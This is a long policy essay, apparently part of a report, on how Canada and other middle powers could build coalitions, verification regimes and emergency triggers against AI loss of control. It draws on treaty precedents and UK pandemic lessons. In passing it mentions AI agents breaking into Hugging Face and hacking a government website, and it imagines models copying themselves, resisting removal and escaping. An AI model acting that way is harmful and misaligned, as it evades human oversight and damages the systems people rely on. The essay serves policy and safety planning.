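The best defence of this order is Carney's argument at Davos that a country has to become less vulnerable before it can take a principled stand. Whether that works depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. The planned public supercomputer is due by 2031, the adoption target runs to 2034, and Canada's promise to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security runs to 2035. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, Canada could finish all of this and still have years to press for limits. If it is five years away, as Krueger estimates, Canada would become less vulnerable at about the time it was too late to press for them.

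Several developments due in the next year or so could change the judgement. If the new security legislation gave someone the power to demand information from AI developers, or to disconnect computers during an AI emergency, it would show that the government had begun to plan for a loss of control over AI. A detailed plan for frontier AI, among the forty that the strategy promises, would show the same. Publishing the safety terms of the Cohere deal would help, particularly if they let the institute hold back a release. At the 2027 summit with the European Union, where leaders intend to define Canada's new status, the government could agree to adopt Europe's rules for the most capable models.

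The most telling evidence that Canada takes loss of control seriously would come if it sacrificed another interest to address it. Canada has shown that it will irritate Washington over minerals, defence contracts and cloud computing. Outsiders would have good reason to rank loss of control higher among Canada's priorities if Carney brought up limits on superintelligence with Trump while a trade deal was at stake, or made Cohere accept a restriction that its American competitors did not face. They should rank it lower if LawZero received much less than the maximum announced, or if the institute spent its new money mainly on certifying consumer products.

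## Building a coalition of states

Canada signed both of the international declarations on AI safety that heads of government issued in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland led the first, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of 21 September. France organised the second, the "Paris Call for AI safety and security" of 9 November. Neither is a treaty, so neither is legally binding.

A government that wants more than this has to decide what to ask for, whom to invite first, whether companies may sign, whether to wait for the United States and China, and how members will check on one another. These choices depend on each other. The United States might agree to share incident reports but would almost certainly reject a ban on superintelligence. A promise to share reports also needs much less checking than a promise not to train a model.

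### What to ask for

The September text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. The first is for companies to adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. The second is for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted expertise. The third is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

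The idea of thresholds is the most ambitious part. If states agreed in advance that a particular test result would trigger a meeting, they wouldn't have to argue each time about whether to meet. But the leaders didn't say what the thresholds should be, who would measure them or what the meeting could decide.

The signatories of the Paris Call make promises themselves. In the text published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across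 borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down "including during training and internal use".

Those last words fill a gap in the September text, because a rule about testing before release might not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Other promises are weaker than they look. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that allows no outside testing today could say it already complies. The signatories promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

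The official versions also differ by a word. The Élysée's French text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text both list verification among the areas where the signatories want quick results. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out. The Canadian version may just be an earlier draft, but verification is among the hardest things to get states to accept, so Canadian officials should find out which text Carney signed.

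| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Finland and Norway | France |
| States | 20, plus the European Commission | 6 on every official list, 3 more on the Dutch list |
| Companies | None | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| Main content | Requests to companies, governments and UN members | Promises by the signatories |
| New institution | Explore one for standards, verification and meetings at capability thresholds | Explore whether a mechanism for sharing incidents would help |
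| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Germany, the EU's institutions, Google, Meta |
| Legal force | None | None |

Neither declaration contains a call to slow AI development, so a government that shares Krueger's fears would get information from them but no protection against superintelligence. They are still a sensible place to start, because a state that refuses to share incident reports is unlikely to let inspectors into its data centres.

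### Whom to invite first

The September signatories were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By a rough calculation, these twenty states produce about 15 per cent of the world's GDP and have about 6 per cent of its people. They would fall short of both 20 per cent thresholds in the proposal for a middle-power agreement backed by trade pressure.

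The group's strength is its geographical spread. Kenya and South Africa are unlikely to support rules that rich countries wrote for themselves, and a new UN institution would need votes from Africa and Asia. That probably explains why the leaders promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The group is weaker in the chip supply chain because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not sign, although the Netherlands and Germany did.

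The signatories of the Paris Call are harder to establish. Canada's list, published on the day, has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The declaration was open to new signatures, so those three may have joined overnight. But according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders who took part in the meeting came from the same nine states, so someone may have copied the list of participants instead of the list of signatories.

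The UK government's own account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), doesn't mention signing anything. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. An official should count six states as certain and check with the other three.

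Five of those six had also signed in September, so France was the only clear addition. The second declaration brought in companies, but fifteen of the September states, including Germany, were missing from it.

Leaders have also disagreed about whether a coalition should start with allies. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on advanced AI and said they wanted to keep it from authoritarian governments (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026)). Britain took the opposite view in 2023, when it invited China to Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, argued that any serious plan for AI safety had to involve every leading AI power from the start.

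Sunak's approach was closer to a compromise. Every country at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a statement describing the risks. A smaller group of "like-minded governments and AI companies" separately agreed to test models before release. This is a good model for a middle power, because a wide group can agree on the danger while a smaller one does work that requires trust. Including everyone in both tasks usually produces an agreement that requires very little.

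### Whether companies may sign

The companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has the same companies except Sakana AI. According to the Canadian list, four civil society bodies also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

The case for including companies is that they have the models. OpenAI can promise to build a shutdown mechanism for its internal tests, which no signatory government can order it to do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 leaders in June not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially, which is close to the institution that the September leaders wanted to explore.

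Companies that already accept outside testing have the least to lose by signing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta were absent and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Competitors that don't sign can ignore the commitments, so a signatory that falls behind may decide to abandon its own.

The text is also weak on American companies. Signatories promise to obey safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main national authority is the US government, which hasn't signed and prefers voluntary arrangements. If Washington sets no standard, it is unclear what the two companies have promised to obey.

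Putting governments and companies in one document also makes it harder to see who has failed. If the public repository is still empty in a year, each side can blame the other. Two texts would be better. In one, companies would list what they will do and by when. In the other, governments would say what they will turn into law if the companies don't follow through. Governments would also be freer to ask for things that the companies dislike.

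### Whether to wait for Washington and Beijing

France first tried to include the United States. Anne Le Hénanff, its minister for digital affairs, met her G7 counterparts in September and October to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. On 4 November she told the French Senate that the effort had failed. The United States wouldn't join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, which summarises a report by Politico Europe.

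A White House official told Politico that the French proposal was vaguely defined and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. He said the Super Intelligence Force already brought government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

The complaint about vagueness may have had some basis. After the ministers' meeting on 20 October, France published a summary under its own name that mentioned only considering closer coordination and a possible group. A narrower proposal, such as a shared form for reporting incidents and a list of people to call, would have been harder to dismiss as bureaucracy. But the American alternative, a domestic task force, doesn't do the same job, because Canada and France would learn what went wrong in an American laboratory only if Washington decided to tell them.

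Waiting also has a drawback that was left out of the request. Clayton's task force is due to report in early February 2027, and by then the United States will have taken over the G7 presidency from France. Le Hénanff plans to reopen the talks in December. If she fails again, the United States, which refused the group, will set the agenda for the following year. She said France would keep working on the issue in Europe, where it can use its own AI evaluation institute.

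Despite the refusal, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call five days after Le Hénanff spoke, though his government didn't sign.

Britain wants to work through the G20, which includes both superpowers. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its G20 presidency in 2027 (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He compared this to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026).

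By 30 November the plan had a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

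Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Manchester summit will take place on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The G20 has a better record of agreement on AI than its reputation suggests. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. None of them described AI governance in terms of a race or rivalry, and each presidency built on the work of the last, even during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. This shows that the G20 can keep producing texts that Washington and Beijing will both accept. It is much weaker evidence that the texts change anything, since both governments were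 competing hard in AI during those years and the G20's 2019 AI principles aren't binding.

The G20 decides by consensus, so Trump can block the compact or weaken it until it has little effect. Associated Press contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. The summit is also a year away, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait until then to act. The sensible course is to use the year to get a smaller group working on incident reports and common tests, and then offer the G20 something that already exists.

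### Lessons from landmines and the ozone layer

Middle powers have twice helped create major treaties on cross-border dangers, once without the great powers and once with the United States.

By 1996, talks on landmines had stalled in forums where any state could block a decision. That October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria drafted the text, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and South Africa, Belgium and others joined them in a core group. The group worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

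The core group let in any state that accepted the aim of a total ban, and it voted on decisions where necessary. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States stayed out, as did China, Russia and India. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty worked mainly because mines were of limited military use to most of the countries that gave them up, and because a country that cleared its own fields saved its own people's lives whatever other countries did. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The stigma against mines also affected some countries outside the treaty, including the United States, which used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991.

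The mine ban treaty's weakness became clear when members felt threatened by a state outside it. Russia never joined and used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's, the last of the five, in February, leaving about 160 members. Ukraine has said it is suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't allow. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the September declaration on AI later the same year, so these governments still believe in international rules but won't accept a limit that a dangerous neighbour ignores.

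The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland had pressed for controls since the early 1980s in what diplomats called the Toronto Group. The United States, one of the largest producers, also belonged to the group, and American officials had calculated that the protocol would save their country far more than it cost. DuPont, the biggest manufacturer, came to support international limits in 1986. It expected substitutes to become available and didn't want American rules that its foreign competitors would escape.

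The negotiators designed the protocol so that joining became more attractive as it grew:

1. It took effect only when at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.
2. Members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside, which would otherwise have gained the members' lost business.
3. Poorer countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards.
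4. Members could tighten the limits as the science improved. The first target was to halve the use of CFCs, and later ones ended it almost completely.

Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

| | Landmines | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What middle powers did | Led the talks and refused exceptions | Pressed early and hosted | Issued declarations |
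| Great powers | Stayed out | The US helped lead | Neither has signed |
| Benefit of acting without them | Large | Small | Small for prevention, larger for defence at home |
| Substitute | Other weapons | New chemicals | Narrow AI tools for some uses |
| Money at stake | Little | Moderate | Enormous |
| Proof of harm | Visible injuries | A measured hole over Antarctica | Incidents, but no catastrophe |

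Unlike the landmine treaty, an AI agreement without the superpowers would bring little immediate benefit. If twenty states without frontier developers promised not to build superintelligence, they would give up little and be barely safer. The landmine treaty is a more useful model for how to negotiate an agreement than for which states to include, because a small group that fixes its aim in advance can write a clear text quickly and let others decide whether to join.

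The ozone case is closer in structure, since a few producers cause a global danger. Washington led on ozone once it believed that Americans would gain from a limit, and a large company helped when it preferred common rules to rules for itself alone. Several heads of AI companies now express a similar preference about slowing down. But they have no substitute to sell that is as valuable as what they would give up, and the White House expects to gain from more AI. Middle powers can work on both problems by paying for research on safer systems and by giving American officials evidence about the risk to Americans.

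### How members would check on each other

The landmine treaty has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves each year, and campaigners publish their own survey. The ozone treaty is easier to monitor because the chemicals it controls end up in the air. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against it. AI leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to look for the computers.

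The most detailed design for such a coalition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would forbid using more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train any model.

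| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Reported beforehand, with approved methods only, and American and Chinese inspectors must both agree |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of existing models, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Californian law mentioned earlier counts a model as frontier only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the level of the ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so training it would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models.

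Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a declared building, where inspectors could enforce the limits. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in total in 2025. They could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

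Counting chips isn't enough, because better methods keep reducing the computation a model needs. The researchers cite an estimate that this amount falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> today. The researchers therefore also propose banning research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

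A state that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Punishments would start with extra monitoring and sanctions. States outside the agreement would get no chips. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt a project, and the draft claims a right of self-defence that may include acting first.

The researchers acknowledge serious drawbacks to their plan, which would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also concede that neither superpower was worried enough to sign. A determined state might hide a small cluster, since the researchers expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

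Two other weaknesses matter more for a middle power. The United States and China would be the ruling council's only initial members, and each could veto its decisions, including inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the researchers took as their model, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The two countries would still have their own spies and satellites, but Canada would have to rely on what they chose to tell it. The draft allows the council to admit states with particular leverage over AI, and a country such as the Netherlands should make a seat a condition of joining.

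The plan also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe and that training new ones is the main danger. When the researchers wrote it, they thought existing systems could not obviously do much to advance research towards superintelligence. A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI able to improve itself without human help had come much closer. If AI systems can do the forbidden research, inspectors will have to examine what those systems are working on, which is harder than measuring how many chips a training run uses. The researchers warned that delay would make inspection harder in this way.

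Even so, the draft is useful to an official who doesn't expect anyone to sign it soon. The researchers would build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and the incident reports and shared tests of the autumn declarations would fit the first stage. Middle powers could also fund work on chips that report how people use them. The researchers cite an estimate that versions able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, so the work has to start well before the negotiations.

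### Whether such coalitions last

The weakness in Carney's idea of different coalitions for different problems is that a group with no treaty, staff or budget depends on the leaders who formed it, and they leave office or lose interest. Macron, who organised the Paris Call, must step down in May 2027, six months before the Manchester summit. The Paris signatories set no timetable and named nobody to run their repository.

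The earlier AI summits support the critics' case. Fifteen months after hosting the Bletchley summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the next large summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Downing Street complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The summits' focus had shifted from safety towards opportunity, and no permanent body was responsible for keeping the original promises.

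Defenders of ad hoc coalitions reply that permanent bodies are often too slow to help. Axworthy got a treaty in fourteen months after the established forums had failed. Macron produced a declaration seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian one, and only days after the G7, a far older group, had failed to agree on something less ambitious. If superintelligence could arrive within five years, a coalition that acts this year and dissolves in three years may do more good than an organisation that starts work in 2032.

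Speed is a strong reason to take a first step, but only if the step changes something. The parts of the Bletchley process that survived were the ones with staff and regular work, such as the scientific report that Bengio chairs and the British institute. The Paris signatories rely on an existing network of national testing institutes. The 2008 working groups that Burnham admires led to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 and which still monitors the world's banks.

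A middle power could do the same on a small scale by offering to host a secretariat of ten or twenty people for the Paris Call and fund it for five years. Its staff would run the repository, receive incident reports and publish a list of signatories that had submitted nothing. Canada has an AI safety institute, has signed both declarations and could easily afford it. A country would not need Washington's permission to make this offer, but the secretariat would have little to report unless American companies kept their promises.

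## Giving the priority an owner, money and triggers

A priority can fade inside one government as easily as a coalition can. In February 2017 Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, noted at a meeting of a ministerial committee on emergencies that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced, but the committee never met again. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that when Covid-19 arrived three years later, the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, although many people had thought it among the best prepared in the world.

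### A high rank and a poor plan

British planners had prepared for the wrong disease. In 2019 their worst case was 820,000 deaths for influenza but only 200 for any other new infection, because they had modelled the latter on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. They assumed that the influenza plan would work for any larger pandemic. They also assumed mass illness would happen and planned to cope with it, so nobody built a system for large-scale testing, tracing and isolation. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, told the inquiry that it didn't have the staff to plan for many scenarios. That is a reasonable explanation for having few scenarios, but it doesn't explain why the estimated deaths in the two it had were so far apart.

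Rehearsals exposed many of the gaps but led to little change. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. It produced twelve actions, but nobody was assigned to carry them out. Officials never wrote one of the items, a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day influenza exercise. It produced 22 lessons and the finding that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

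Ministers set up a board to act on the lessons of Cygnus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. The board stopped meeting for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, months into the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still unfinished.

Hallett also found that responsibility was spread across a "labyrinthine" set of bodies. For eleven years the government stated in its risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and doubts that it existed. A low risk ranking did not cause any of these failures.

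The government has since fixed some of these problems. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) reported that one ministerial committee now oversees resilience, and that the Cabinet Office leads on each risk to the whole country jointly with the department with expertise in the subject. Hallett wanted to abolish the system of lead departments, but ministers kept it because departments have the contacts and expertise. Each catastrophic risk now has an internal plan with thresholds for when the Cabinet Office takes over, and the government intends to hold a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

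Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, used an invented enterovirus instead of influenza, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy of 2011, and Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* reports about £1 billion in funding for it. The government is still slow to publish exercise findings. Hallett asked for a report within three months of every exercise, but the government allows itself up to twelve months and promised the full findings of Pegasus for winter 2026, about a year after the main phases ended.

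### The same steps for AI

Governments need to decide who is responsible for handling an AI emergency before one happens. In September 2026 Andy Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports. The seat helps when ministries disagree, but it doesn't settle who would run the response to an escaped model. In February a Cabinet Office minister had answered an MP's question about loss of control by pointing to the science department's private risk register. Asked separately what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government, Narayan pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. That research is useful, but it won't get organisations such as hospitals and cloud companies to work together at short notice.

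The arrangement for pandemics would suit AI well, with the science department owning the risk and the Cabinet Office sharing the lead. An outsider can easily spot a failure by asking departments who would chair the first meeting after an AI escapes. If two departments name each other, nobody owns the risk.

The owner also needs technical staff who can judge a frontier model without relying on the developer's claims. Britain has such staff at the AI Security Institute, where one team monitors how organisations are deploying frontier systems and gives the government risk assessments. But paying for staff doesn't guarantee access to the models. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’,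 minister warns* describes a White House ban on British access to the newest American models, which ended in October after Narayan lobbied against it.

For a time, one of the best testing bodies in the world could not test the models that mattered most. A country with a smaller institute, such as Canada, should negotiate as hard for access to models as for money. The sign of failure is a long gap between a model's release and the institute's first assessment, during which ministers can only repeat what the company has told them.

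Several governments have begun to rehearse for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyber attacks. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, helped develop the programme, so Canada could easily run the exercise for its own ministers. RAND runs a similar series in the United States that simulates a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers.

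The French cyber security agency, ANSSI, prepared an exercise for the Paris AI summit. In its script, *AI & Cyber* (2025), attackers poison an AI system's training data, and their targets include an airport. Britain will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will respond to simulated cyber attacks and other security threats.

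At least one such exercise should have no human attacker, so that ministers find out what they would do when there is nobody to arrest, deter or bargain with. Rehearsing only against criminals or hostile states, the obvious opponents, would repeat the mistake of planning only for influenza.

The companies are also rehearsing for a major incident, including how they would educate Congress afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Legislators who haven't prepared may therefore get their first explanation of an accident from the company that caused it.

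### Triggers that oblige ministers to act

A trigger is a rule, agreed before a crisis, that requires a decision when a particular event occurs. Without one, a minister in a crisis can nearly always find a reason to wait for better information. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that a compulsory lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. By the time ministers first considered a lockdown, it was too late to avoid one.

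Some published thresholds come too late to trigger preventive action. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top level of China's disaster plan and with a Californian law. That definition helps a government decide who takes charge of a response, but prevention requires earlier signs, which researchers have started to look for. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) discuss "indications and warning", a term from intelligence work. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call for comprehensive emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

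A set of triggers might look like this. The events and deadlines are invented.

| Event | Who confirms it | What ministers must do |
|---|---|---|
| In a government test, a model copies itself to another server and resists removal | Testing institute | Meet within a week and publish a decision within a month |
| A developer can't account for a running copy of a frontier model for 24 hours | Developer, under a legal duty to report | Put the central crisis team in charge and have data centres search for the copy |
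| A developer refuses the institute access to a new frontier model for 30 days | Testing institute | Tell parliament, and say what the government will do about it |
| Copies that nobody controls are running in domestic data centres | Cyber security agency | Decide within hours whether to order a disconnection |

Each of these triggers requires the minister to decide by a deadline and give reasons, though the minister may decide to do nothing. A rule that shut down data centres automatically would be reckless, because a faulty report could cut off hospitals.

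The last row needs a legal power that Britain may not have. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding an emergency shutdown power to a cyber security bill. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* quotes his warning that British regulators and security services have no quick legal way to force a shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than the government is, agreed that a country would do little to protect itself from a superintelligence built in the United States by switching off access at home.

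They are right about superintelligence, but the argument is much weaker for a smaller accident, such as copies of an escaped model running on computers in Slough. Disconnecting those computers would limit the damage in Britain and remove some of the copies' resources, whatever happened in California. By October the government was less dismissive. After an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, Narayan called a breach of Britain's defences "likely, if not inevitable", and said ministers would explore strengthening parts of the same bill to protect services such as hospitals.

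Middle powers can also fit AI into plans they already have. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, proposes adding AI to Australia's crisis management framework, with a plan that involves AI companies, experts and data centre operators. The article counts both self-replicating AI and misuse by people as crises. This approach costs little, and officials would use procedures they know.

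A trigger's failure is easy to miss. The British thresholds for catastrophic risks are "indicative" and internal, so nobody outside government can tell when an event has crossed one. It is reasonable to keep details secret if they would help an attacker, but a parliamentary committee could see them in private.

A stalled programme should also come to light in Parliament. Hallett recommended a published report at least every three years, setting out the costs of accepting each risk, deadlines, and progress on earlier promises. The government makes a yearly statement instead and considers the recommendation closed. Reporting every year is better, but Hallett had criticised the first statement, in 2023, for having no deadlines by which to judge performance. In October 2026 a Commons committee summoned the leading AI companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told it in writing that governments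 must set the rules. MPs should question the minister next, and ask which tasks are late.

### When waiting removes the choice

Unlike most unfinished plans, a plan to restrain AI may become impossible to finish if governments wait. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments that eventually decide to restrain AI will still be able to do so.

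Barnett starts from a proposal he co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which inspectors would find the world's AI chips and stop very large training runs. The system relies on large clusters being hard to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere.

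Barnett's broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers a model that could do catastrophic harm itself, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. The paper lists fifteen ways governments could lose control of the situation and assesses how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
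|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheating on the monitoring of chips | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Training across many small sites; failure of limits on research | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people |
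| Politics | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the US and China | |

Everything in the last column is knowledge or software. Nobody can withdraw a training method once other researchers have read it. A government can delete a model, but it can't prove to a rival that no copy survives. Training leaves copies on many machines, and even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

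Better methods also weaken any limit on the size of training runs over time. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier would use up a hundredfold margin in a little over four years, and that is the lowest estimate Barnett cites. At the highest, sixtyfold a year, the margin would last less than fourteen months.

The fifteen pathways also make each other more likely. A new leader can in principle reverse a state's refusal to admit inspectors, but while the refusal lasts, a developer there could train a dangerous model, and that can't be undone.

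Nobody knows where the points of no return are, and a government may recognise one only after passing it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, but with measures that fall well short of a halt:

- record where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location
- steer small buyers towards renting time in large data centres
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places
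- pay for research on ways to monitor how people use chips
- make developers report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips
- have the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are

A middle power can do several of these alone, though some conflict with AI sovereignty. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising quickly. A government that helps hundreds of firms buy their own makes the chips harder to find than if it built one big public supercomputer. Canada's C$700 million for small firms' computing would avoid this problem if the firms used it to rent capacity instead of buying chips.

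The classification rests on Barnett's judgement, not on measurements, and it assumes that restraint means limiting training runs. Barnett accepts that the analysis matters less to a government that would be content with legal liability or company reports. The argument about invisible points of no return would support acting now in any year, so although it is a good reason to start cheap preparations, a government can't use it to decide when to order something expensive. Under Barnett's broad definition, the first dangerous model may arrive soon or already exist, given that Burnham was warned that AI able to improve itself had come much closer.

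### What a false alarm costs

Acting early on poor evidence also does harm. Hallett wanted far better preparation but warned that the disruption from a false alarm can exceed the harm of an actual outbreak, and that people who hear too many warnings stop believing them. The swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 had less impact than a typical influenza season. Seven years later, participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of it instead of reading the plans.

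The June order against Anthropic may have been a false alarm about AI. If the officials behind it had no better evidence than the minor flaws the company described, they cut off allied governments for little benefit and gave them a reason to distrust the next emergency order.

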